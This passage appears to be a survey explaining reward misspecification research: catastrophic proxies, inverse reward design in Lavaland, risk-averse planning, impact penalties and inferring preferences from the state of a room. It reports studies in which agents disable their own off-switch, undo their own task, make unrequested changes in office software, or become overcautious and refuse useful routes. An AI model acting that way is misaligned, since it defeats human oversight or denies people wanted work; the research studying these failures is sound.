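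In general, when people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists if the guarantee permits even one wrong value, because the proxy could give the worst state a 1. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also undervalue each of those, so five perfect states would require six wrong values (provided people use at least three different values in all). The guarantee becomes harder to achieve as the world grows. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9% of them and still prefer the worst one.

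This proves that a catastrophic proxy exists among those that pass the test, but not that training would find it, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Estimating how likely that is would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. They note that even under the natural assumption that training favours simple proxies, the estimate could be almost anything, depending on the formal language used to measure simplicity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are stronger in this respect because they apply to every proxy that omits an attribute.

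A rough calculation shows that a disastrous error can be possible but unlikely. If the agent's one error fell on a random setting and took a random value between 0 and 1, the crash would rank highest only 2.5% of the time. The odds can be much worse in a larger world. With 1,000 disastrous settings, each with a 1% chance of such an error, there is a 63% chance that at least one scores above 0.9.

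The railway example also shows that silence about an outcome isn't always dangerous. If people had given values for the first three settings and nobody had thought of the crash, an agent that gave the crash a default value of 0, or even 0.5, would still send both trains straight. It would choose the crash only if its method scored an outcome with no evidence above the best outcome people had valued.

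Training would rule out the crash if it instead guaranteed that no single value was wrong by more than 0.4. The crash could then score at most 0.4, and the best setting would score at least 0.5. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal post about the same research, acknowledges that such limits filter out the worst proxies but argues that they are not feasible in practice, because one small region of error anywhere in the world would break them.

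Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about likelihood by treating people's values as random and averaging over them. They prove a lower bound on how much information about those values a fixed objective must contain for a highly capable system to optimise it safely. The bound is the product of two quantities. One grows as good outcomes become rarer, and the other is 1 divided by the chance that the system could bring about a given outcome. An objective that picked out a single good outcome would be useless if the system could not bring that outcome about, so the objective needs to include many alternatives.

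If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, then the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

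Their proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so evidence about one reveals nothing about the others. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but the groups are still independent. Learned reward models that generalise well can use evidence about some outcomes to predict the values of others, so the bound may overstate how much people would have to specify.

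Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy can contain very little information and still improve on the starting point if the system optimises it only gently. The recommender's incomplete objective likewise leaves people better off than the chronological feed for most of the route in the table, until revenue and engagement each pass about 6.7.

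## The robot that meets lava it was never told about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender took its incomplete objective literally. A system could instead treat a written objective as evidence about what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Alice, an engineer whose robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. Alice expects only dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward for those. In use, the robot comes to lava. Her reward still returns a number for lava, but she never considered that number, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into the lava.

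The method relies on how engineers usually design rewards. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a company that builds a warehouse full of imitation living rooms, where roboticists adjust the reward until a tidying robot behaves well. The finished reward is good evidence of what the company wants in rooms like those, but much weaker evidence of what it wants when the robot encounters something the warehouse lacked.

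### From a written reward to a posterior

The reward is again a weighted sum of features, here the numbers of steps, grass cells and lava cells on a route. Let w be the true weights, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the routes that the written reward produces in the training world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer writes a given reward with a probability proportional to

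exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w·φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The posterior over the true weights is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with six steps on dirt and one with four steps, two of them on grass. Each step subtracts 1 point, and each grass cell adds either 0 or −3, with equal probability. Alice's reward sends the robot along the dirt route. If grass is worth −3, the true values of the dirt and grass routes are −6 and −10, and a designer with β = 1 has a 98% chance of choosing a reward that leads to the dirt route. If grass is worth 0, the values are −6 and −4, and that chance is 12%. Alice's choice therefore raises the probability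 that grass is worth −3 from 50% to 89%.

Neither route contains lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats lava and grass as independent, the probabilities for lava don't change. Assuming that Alice chooses more reliably makes no difference. With β = 5, the probability that grass is bad exceeds 99.99%, but the probabilities for lava are still the same as in the prior.

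The same is true if Alice did write a number for lava. Every such number produces the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the method treats them all as equally likely. That is sensible for a number nobody checked, but if an engineer deliberately wrote −100 for lava and then tested only on lava-free maps, the method would ignore the warning.

Z(w) is hard to compute, because each possible reward requires working out what the robot would do under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a sample of possible rewards. In the other, the robot works out its best behaviour in the training world, pretends that it watched an expert behave that way β times, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on those imaginary demonstrations. The demonstrations can't include lava, just as the courier could never reach the island.

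### Averaging and worst-case planning

Suppose a cell of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, and crossing it saves four steps worth 1 point each. Going around the lava counts as zero.

| Value of lava | Value of crossing |
|---|---|
| −10 | −6 |
| 0 | +4 |
| +10 | +14 |
| Average | +4 |
| Worst case | −6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, because crossing has an expected reward of +4 and going round has 0. As with the box of old papers, the robot's uncertainty doesn't change its choice, so it behaves as if lava were neutral. *Worst-case planning* scores each route by the least favourable reward function that remains plausible. Crossing then scores −6, so the robot goes round.

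On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell accepted that averaging can be reasonable. Nothing in the robot's evidence distinguishes lava from a magic carpet that would carry it straight to the target. The case for caution has to come instead from the general knowledge that the world contains catastrophes and dead ends.

A designer could put that knowledge into the prior. Adding a 5% chance that lava is worth −100 lowers its average value to −5, so crossing is worth −1 and even the averaging robot goes round. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that this works only if the bad tail is longer than the good one. An equal chance of +100 would bring the average back to zero. Hadfield-Menell defends worst-case planning because it allows for catastrophes without anyone having to specify their probabilities.

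The prior still matters a great deal. For lava, a robot that averages over possible rewards follows the prior's mean, and one that plans for the worst case follows its lower end. A NIPS 2017 reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* asked what to do about this dependence on the prior.

The robot's worst-case value for lava can depend on how much computation is available. In practice, the robot draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and uses the worst one. If lava's value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the lowest of ten draws averages about −3.1, and the lowest of 100 about −5.0. Crossing the lava saves 4 points, so the robot would typically cross with ten draws and go round with 100.

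The most direct remedy is to put lava on a training map. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell combines rewards written for several training worlds by multiplying the evidence from each. Suppose Alice writes a reward for a second map that has lava, and that reward leads the robot to go round the lava. With β = 1, the probability that lava is worth −10 rises from 33% to 98%. Crossing is then worth −5.8 on average, so the robot goes round under either rule. But this only helps with hazards that somebody has thought of.

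### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that optimised the written reward literally with robots that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst case, and counted how often each robot's route touched lava.

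| Version | What the robot detects | Result of inferring the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Less contact with lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training but disagree about lava | Less contact with lava |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | About as good as in the simpler versions |
| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, but a classifier labels each cell as dirt, grass or target before the written reward scores it | Much worse, as for the literal robot |

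In the reward-hacking version, one sensor reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. The two sensors always agree on the training maps, so those maps can't show which one Alice's reward should depend on. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, a lava cell could be worth either, and its worst case is −0.2. A real target is worth 1 whichever sensor is used, so the cautious robot goes to the real target.

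The raw-observation version is the more impressive result, because the robot had no category for lava. The designer's reward was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, with values of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot could still avoid lava if, for example, one of the 50 numbers measured heat and all familiar terrain were cold. The weight on heat would then have no effect in training, so the posterior would leave it uncertain. Because lava is hot, its value would also be uncertain, and a robot planning for the worst case would avoid it.

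The classifier has no label for lava, so it must call each lava cell dirt, grass or target, and a literal robot will head for any cell labelled "target". If each lava cell had a one in three chance of getting that label, a map with five lava cells would contain at least one false target 87% of the time. The classifier also makes the inferring robot's task harder, because the robot has to explain behaviour based on these labels with a reward that is linear in the raw numbers. When the labels are not a linear function of those numbers, it is harder to find a reward that fits the behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward is.

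Raw observations can fail too, if they have too few dimensions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably do badly if the robot saw only each cell's colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose that dirt is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), grass is (0, 0.6, 0) and a target is (1, 1, 0), and that the robot has learned their values exactly. Only one set of three weights fits, and it gives pure red lava a value of 1.33, more than the target. Because there is no uncertainty about the weights, worst-case planning does not make the robot any more cautious.

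The experiments don't show how much each part of the method contributed, because the comparison changed both the inference and the planning rule. They also counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. One NIPS reviewer called the environments simple toys and wanted a real task with a reward written by a person.

### What "safe" is measured against

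Worst-case planning also requires us to choose where each reward function's zero is, which averaging doesn't. Rewards, like Bradley–Terry scores, have no fixed zero, so each function in the posterior can have its zero in a different place. For example, we could set the value of crossing the lava to zero in every function, instead of the value of going round.

| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
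|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Going round set to zero** | | | | | |
| Cross | −6 | 4 | 14 | 4 | −6 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Crossing set to zero** | | | | | |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round | 6 | −4 | −14 | −4 | −14 |

Both halves of the table represent the same preferences, and in each, crossing scores 4 higher on average. But the worst-case robot goes round in the first half and crosses in the second. The appendix of *Inverse Reward Design* shows that, in general, if one of two actions always counts as zero, the robot will choose it unless the other is better under every reward function in the sample.

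Hadfield-Menell ran into this problem in practice. He said on AXRP that his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. The inference program had left a different arbitrary constant in each sampled reward function, and these constants often determined which function counted as the worst. The solution was to choose a point at which all the functions must have the same value. That point also determines what the robot falls back on when it is very uncertain, so a designer who wants special behaviour in that case has "to say what to do".

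Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points. The simplest assigns the robot's initial state a value of zero under every reward function. If everything else is very uncertain, the robot stays where it is. The second assigns zero to the average feature counts from training, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have crossed in training.

The third compares each route with all the others available. It takes the route's reward and subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all routes. When one route has a clearly higher reward than the rest, that logarithm is close to the best route's reward, so a route's score is roughly how far it falls short of the best one.

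To compare the three, suppose the target is worth 10 points. The way around the lava takes eight steps, and the way across takes four, one of them on lava. Training trips also took eight steps, all on dirt.

| Reference point | Worst case for crossing | Worst case for going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −4 | 2 | go round |
| Training feature counts | −6 | 0 | go round |
| Other routes | −6.1 | −14.0 | cross |

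With the third reference point, the cautious robot drives into the lava. This method counts a missed opportunity as a loss, and going around the lava would miss 14 points if lava were worth +10. The first two reference points differ when the value of something familiar is also uncertain. If the target might be worth much more than 10, a robot measured against its training trips has a reason to keep going, because standing still could score far below them. If the robot is measured against its initial state, standing still always scores zero.

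In preliminary tests, the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it would have taken in training. They expect the right fallback to depend on the situation, since staying put would be a poor choice in a burning building, for instance.

The robot can plan against the reward function that is worst for the whole route or against the worst one at each step, and this choice made an even larger difference in these tests. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, since different steps can use incompatible reward functions. It was also substantially more robust, probably because the sample of reward functions was small. Suppose there are three kinds of unfamiliar terrain, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being bad in any sampled function.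 The probability that at least one of ten sampled functions makes all three bad is only 31%. The step-by-step version only needs each terrain to be bad in at least one of the ten, which has a probability of 95%.

### The unfamiliar pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid good things as well as bad ones. Their example is a giant pot of gold. If the training maps contained no gold, its weight is as undetermined as that of lava, so the robot treats the two alike.

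In the lava table, going round the unfamiliar cell saves the robot 6 points if the cell is worth −10, but loses 4 points if it is neutral and 14 if it is worth +10. If these three values are equally likely, this caution loses 4 points on average each time the robot meets something new, so it is a poor policy where new things are as likely to help as to harm. If the bad case were −100 instead of −10, going round would be better by 26 points on average.

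Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make the objection more forcefully. They call a robot overly conservative if it refuses to cross a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. They argue that a robot's caution should depend on what is at stake. A self-driving car that detects a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can usually carry on. Even a car might never merge onto a busy motorway if it planned only for unlikely disasters.

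With more information, the robot could tell gold from lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that approach. Other work has kept the same posterior and looked for a less extreme planning rule.

### Rules between the average and the worst case

Brown and colleagues combine the average with the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

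score = λ × average + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk

If the worst cases are the worst third, the lava crossing scores 4λ − 6(1 − λ), so the robot crosses when λ is above 0.6. A vacuum cleaner might have a λ of 0.9 and a car 0.1. The designer has to choose λ and the share of cases explicitly, so the degree of caution no longer depends on the number of samples. For the bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the average of the worst 10% is about −3.5, however many samples the program draws to estimate it. In experiments, this method had better average reward and robustness than earlier methods that considered only the average or only the worst case.

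Another approach subtracts a penalty for variance, which measures how much a route's value differs between reward functions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared it with worst-case planning on 12-by-12 grids. A penalty equal to the variance worked better than one 100 times as large, and better than taking the worst of 10 or 100 samples. But the cautious robots also showed what Liampas calls "blindness to success". While the true reward was still uncertain, they took very safe routes with much lower rewards, and in examples with stronger caution they tended to stay near their starting point.

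Variance penalties can also go wrong in ways that worst-case planning doesn't. The variance of the lava cell is about 67, so subtracting it once gives the crossing a score of −63, and the robot would rather accept a guaranteed loss of 60. Worst-case planning would accept a guaranteed loss of at most 6. A variance penalty also penalizes good surprises. An unfamiliar cell worth either 0 or 20 can't do any harm, but it scores −90 because its average is 10 and its variance is 100. The result also depends on the units, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Liampas's finding that subtracting the variance once works best may therefore not carry over to tasks with rewards on another scale.

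If a person has demonstrated the task, the demonstration can replace the three reference points from Lavaland. Brown and colleagues consider scoring a policy by how much better or worse it does than the demonstrator under each reward function. Measured this way, the *regret* of a perfect imitation is zero, whatever the true reward is. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that a cautious robot will then imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain, but can do better where the posterior is confident. If the demonstrator carelessly cuts across the grass and other evidence shows that grass is bad, the robot can keep to the path. But if the demonstrator walks past an unfamiliar pot of gold, the robot will too, because it is uncertain what the gold is worth.

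## The unbroken vase and the default of leaving things as they are

Alice never thought of lava when she wrote her robot's reward, but people also leave out things they see every day. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. Read literally, her instruction gives the vase a value of zero, so the robot walks over it if that is the shortest route. Such omissions are common because people easily forget preferences that the world already satisfies.

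One remedy is to discourage the robot from changing things in general. Another is to treat the vase's survival as evidence that Alice wants it whole.

### Penalties for change

An *impact penalty* is meant to protect the vase without the list of attributes that freezing would require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward as

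task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state that the robot's effects are measured against, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The robot can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but saving a few steps doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But one broken vase already makes that impossible, so the robot might as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which considers every state s the world could be in:

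d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, and R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from x to s and 0 if it can't, so the penalty is the average loss of access to states. A discounted version of R gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose there are 100 vases, and the robot can go anywhere and break any vase but can't mend one. Breaking one vase cuts off every state in which that vase is whole, which is half of all states, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second raises d to 0.75. But the tenth adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most. Learning those weights would require some of the human feedback that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

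*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the total reward the robot could earn from auxiliary function i if it took the action now and then acted to maximize that reward. Suppose there are three functions, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and breaking the vase would change their values to 10, 4 and 9. The changes add up to 7, out of an original total of 30, so with λ at 0.67, the value in most of the experiments, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.16. Reaching the door is worth 1 point, and discounting over a two-step detour reduces that by less than 0.01, so the robot goes around the vase.

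The auxiliary functions don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in small grid worlds. They argue that this works because very different goals depend on the same things, so a robot that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the one its designers should have written. The method is sensitive to λ, though. Reaching the door ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, which makes the penalty exactly λ, so the robot never goes to the door if λ is above 1.

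### What the baseline assumes

Both penalties need a baseline, and each of the three common ones assumes something different about where the world's good order comes from.

| Baseline | Compares the world with | Assumes that | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | how it was when the robot arrived | people have already arranged it well | blocks changes that people want |
| Inaction | how it would be if the robot had never acted | it would develop well by itself | undoes the robot's own success |
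| Stepwise inaction | how it would be if the robot had skipped its latest action | people keep adjusting it to what the robot does | ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues showed the first failure in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a departure from the starting state. Robots with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. A robot with no penalty usually left it alone.

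The inaction baseline does not penalize the meal, because the customer would have eaten without the robot. It fails when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the robot earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that would have smashed it. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so every later step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under discounted relative reachability, the robot collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt.

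Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by penalizing each action only once. A vase placed on a moving belt is still whole at the next step, so the program has to look ahead and compare how the world would develop after the action and after doing nothing. With this baseline, both penalties passed all of Krakovna and colleagues' main tests. But if the robot is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so it gets no added penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

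The two penalties also differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability penalises only losses, and in Turner and colleagues' tests a robot using it disabled its own off-switch, since staying on made no state harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well, which stopped the robot from disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements people would welcome.

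### Unrequested changes by language agents

Recent tests of language models that operate office software use a stricter default. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks a list of permitted changes and counts almost any other change as damage. An assistant asked to reply to a customer about an outage may not also comment on the linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs included an unlisted change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, which permitted no change until the assistant had asked what the user meant. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unlisted change. The benchmark records whether the user authorised a change, so a useful comment on the ticket counts the same as a harmful one.

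Training against such changes works well when engineers can name them. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents rewarded only for outcomes solved their tasks but broke unstated rules, such as reading something before changing it, in nearly every episode. Penalising those violations nearly eliminated them while task success stayed high. Training works less well when a change both helps and harms. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. A penalty on harming the absent team reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%).

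### Reading the room as evidence

Shah and colleagues object that impact penalties discourage all side effects, including ones people want. Their alternative starts from the fact that Alice lived in the house before the robot arrived. A vase in the middle of a busy room breaks easily, and this one is still whole, so she has probably been walking around it.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, the vase would survive until now with probability 0.95, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.2. Finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to

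0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) = 0.83

If Alice moved in only yesterday, the vase would probably have survived anyway. With survival probabilities of 0.99 if she cares about it and 0.9 if she doesn't, the same calculation gives a 0.52 probability that she cares, which is hardly more than the robot started with. The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose a broken vase loses 10 points if Alice cares and none if she doesn't, and going round it loses 6. At 0.83, walking over the vase has an expected loss of 8.3, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes round. At 0.52, the expected loss is 5.2, so it walks over the vase.

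*Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, Shah and colleagues' method, extends this reasoning to many features at once. These include broken vases, carpet underfoot and the position of each door, each with its own weight. The probability of the room as the robot finds it is

P(room | weights) = Σ P(past | weights)

where the sum covers every past that could have ended in this room. The program looks for the weights that make the room most probable, together with a prior that favours small weights:

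1. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived, following the noisy model of choice.
2. It guesses a set of weights and works out how Alice would behave under them.
3. It considers all the pasts that end in the present room and weights each by its probability under the guess.
4. As in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it raises the weight on any feature that is more common in those pasts than in Alice's typical behaviour under the guess, and lowers the weight on any that is less common.
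5. It repeats this until the weights settle, then adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the written one.

Suppose the initial guess is that Alice has no preferences. She would then wander about and sometimes break the vase. But broken vases don't mend, so if the vase is intact now, it was never broken. The weight on broken vases therefore falls below zero.

This procedure keeps only the best set of weights. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole posterior. This was slower and noisier, but they note that it could help an agent act cautiously or ask Alice questions.

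### Tests in small and larger worlds

Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small grid worlds. One robot followed the written reward literally, one received a penalty for any change in features from the starting state, and one used relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

| World | Literal | Feature penalty | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
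|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to harvest, no written task | no | no | no | yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the task mentions it | yes | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the task omits it | no | no | no | yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

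The feature penalty did worst with the toy train, which the robot broke at once to keep its location from changing. Penalising change as such can also prevent changes that people want. In the battery worlds, putting a battery in the train uses the battery up for good, so both penalties discouraged this, and the train stopped. Simulating the past did better because one battery was already missing and the train was running, which made sense only if Alice wanted it to run. The method also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, since that explains the missing one almost equally well.

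In the last world, the vase stood nowhere near Alice's route, so it would have survived whether she cared about it or not. The inferred weight was close to zero, and the robot broke the vase. When the room contains no evidence of her preference, the method uses the neutral default. The robot avoided the vase when the researchers replaced Alice's known starting point with a uniform distribution over all possible ones, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

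The robot's inference also depends on how long it assumes Alice has lived there. Suppose the vase has a 0.99 chance of surviving each day if Alice cares about it and 0.9 if she doesn't, and the days are independent. Finding it intact after 30 days then raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.95. A robot that assumes 30 days when she moved in yesterday will be far too confident. In the experiments, such overestimates did little harm to inferences about what to avoid but spoiled inferences about what to do. For example, a robot that wrongly assumes Alice had 100 steps to pick apples, and sees that she picked only two, will infer that she didn't want apples much.

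All of this requires a world small enough for a program to list its possible pasts. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to reconstruct the past from an observed state. One network predicts the action that led to the state and another predicts the state before it, and they repeat this for up to ten steps. The program then simulates forwards from the predicted past under its current reward, and adjusts the reward's weights until the forward and backward paths have similar features, which another network learns.

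They tested this on simulated bodies, taking a single snapshot from a policy already trained for each task. A simpler method rewarded the agent just for resembling the snapshot. GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, also received the action taken and the state that followed.

| Task | Trained policy | Simulating the past | Resembling the snapshot | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
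| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

These are averages of only three training runs, and some vary widely. They show that one moment can reveal a good deal about a goal. For running and hopping, the simpler method did better without simulating any past, since a snapshot of a running body includes its speed, which is nearly enough to identify the task. Simulating the past mattered more when the same state could have come about in several ways. For a body balancing on its front leg, only the full method came close among Lindner and colleagues' own variants. In the grid worlds, with hand-written features, the full method matched the original method, while the simpler one inferred that the robot should save the batteries.

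### Leaving something alone as a choice

In the vase example, Alice's evidence consists of something she didn't do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to interpret such evidence. They treat every piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented the options. If ψ(c) is the course of events that option c stands for, the noisy model gives the probability of choosing it as

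P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers all the options and β measures how reliably the person chooses. A comparison has two options on a screen. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken, and a written reward is a choice among all the rewards the engineer could have written. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path is the result of many choices not to step on it.

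Doing nothing is also an option. Suppose Alice is watching the robot and could switch it off. Letting it continue is 2 points better than stopping it if she approves of its route and 3 points worse if she doesn't. With β = 1, she leaves the switch alone 88% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. If the probability that she approves starts at 50%, her inaction raises it to 95%. If she is out of the house, she leaves the switch alone either way, and the probability stays at 50%. If there is a 50% chance that she is out, her inaction raises the probability that she approves to 64%.

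Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can be wrong about which options a person is choosing from, since it never observes them directly. For example, if Alice is away but the robot believes she is watching, it will take her silence as approval.

The same reasoning applies to what people leave unsaid. As Jeon and colleagues observe, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but anyone who wanted that would have said so. This complicates the vase example, because Alice didn't mention the vase. If she would have mentioned a vase she cared about 90% of the time, her silence is strong evidence that she doesn't care, and the probability that she does drops from 0.83 to 0.32. If she would have mentioned it only 30% of the time, the probability drops only to 0.77. Shah and colleagues' argument depends on the true rate being closer to 30%, which is plausible for vases because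 people seldom warn a guest not to break things, but less plausible for a detailed list of instructions to a removal firm.

### When an undisturbed state is evidence

Each of these calculations compares how likely the present state would be if people cared with how likely it would be if they didn't. When people could not have affected the state, the two probabilities are equal, so the state provides no evidence about what people care about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. Their method could not infer oxygen's value from its presence and might treat it as neutral.

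Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to interfere with wanted changes, as penalties based on the starting state do. The toy train example suggests that the method can avoid this if it has an accurate model of how the world changes by itself. In the sushi restaurant, a dish that hasn't yet reached the customer would be whole whatever anybody wanted, so the fact that it is whole is no reason to save it. A robot whose model left out the belt's movement could easily treat it as a reason.

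People may also have been able to change something but lacked the time. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether Bob wants a tidy room, and assigns the mess a probability of 0.9 if he doesn't and 0.05 if he does. After seeing the mess, it would put the chance that he wants the room tidy at about 5%. If it allows for his workload by raising the 0.05 to 0.7, that chance becomes about 44%. The method tends to mistake neglect for preference because it assumes by default that the person had nothing better to do.

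Lack of power has the same effect. A tenant may hate the carpet but have no right to replace it, and a robot that assumes the tenant chose it will protect it for the tenant. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that many people usually shape a place together, each constrained by the others, but they model a single person optimising everything. In a shared home or an office, the inferred values will mostly be those of whoever had the most control.

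Even in one person's kitchen, an object can be where it is for several reasons. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) distinguish practical fit, convenience, grouping related things and following convention. A jar may be by the stove because its owner uses it daily or because jars usually go there, and a robot can learn much about where to put the owner's other things only from the first reason.

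Observing the same home more than once can help. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges and shelves, six times each. Programs that combined a person's earlier arrangements with the current one generally placed new objects better than programs that used only one or the other. The participants were less consistent than the invented users in earlier datasets, who followed fixed rules. If someone keeps the peanut butter on a different shelf each week, its current place is weak evidence that it has to stay there, but a robot that sees the kitchen only once can't detect this.

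## Offline reinforcement learning that stays within its data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program must learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings, such as a hospital's treatment records or the logs of self-driving cars, with no new trials. Unlike a robot that keeps practising, it can't try something new to find out what happens. Engineers use this method where practice would be slow, expensive or dangerous.

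A complete record contains a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The data can lack information about an action in two ways. If nobody tried the action, there is no evidence of where it leads or how good the result would be. If somebody tried it but nobody recorded a reward, the data show what happened but not how good it was. The states and actions that the data contain are their *support*, so an untried action lies outside the support and an unscored one lies inside it. Researchers usually treat both pessimistically, but the consequences differ a great deal.

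### Why untried actions look good

Many programs learn the value of an action with this rule:

value of an action = reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state

"Best" here means the action with the highest current estimate, and a neural network returns an estimate for every action, including those never tried. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the network's estimates for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. The program uses this as the value of the state and adds it to the value of any recorded action that leads there, which passes the error back to earlier states.

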